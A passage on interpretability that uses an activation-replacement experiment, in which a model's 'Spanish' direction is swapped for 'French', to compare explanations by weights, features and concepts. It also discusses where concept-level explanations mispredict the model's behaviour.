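Gurnee's team gave a model passages in Spanish that never mentioned the language, then asked about them. In some trials, they replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed the question. The results for one passage were as follows.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
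| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was much the same across eight passages. The name of the language was about equally readable in all these tasks, but the replacement affected only some of them.

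One could explain the answer "García Márquez" using the weights. Anyone who has them can calculate the model's exact output for a new passage or after any change to its activations. But the calculation has to be redone for every passage, and nothing in it suggests beforehand that a passage in Italian will lead to an Italian author.

An explanation in terms of features is that the passage activates a direction for "Spanish", which later layers combine with "author". It predicts that other Spanish passages will also lead to authors who write in Spanish, and that replacing the direction will change the author. It doesn't predict which other tasks depend on the direction, so the researchers had to test that separately, and they have no general way to tell in advance.

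The explanation by concept is that the model recognises the passage as Spanish and names a Spanish-language author. This explanation is the shortest and covers the most new cases. For example, we can use it to predict that a Portuguese passage will lead to a Portuguese-language author, without knowing anything about directions or layers. In Yablo's terms, it is also more proportional than a list of activations, because many different activations would have led to the same author.

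But it makes a bad prediction about the fifth task. A person convinced that the passage was French would not continue it in fluent Spanish. After the same replacement, the model called the language French in one task and wrote Spanish in another. It probably continued from the Spanish words themselves, which the replacement had not changed. So it would be a mistake to say that the model writes Spanish *because* it has classified the passage as Spanish, even though a probe could read that classification while the model was writing.

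The label may also be wrong about what the direction stands for. "Spanish" can refer to a language or a nationality, and the answers in the table involve both, since García Márquez was a Colombian who wrote in Spanish and the peseta was the currency of Spain. Researchers could test the label by giving the model an English article about Madrid and asking which currency was used there before the euro. If the direction stands only for text in Spanish, it should be inactive. If it is active, and replacing it again changes "peseta" to "franc", then it covers Spain as well as the language.
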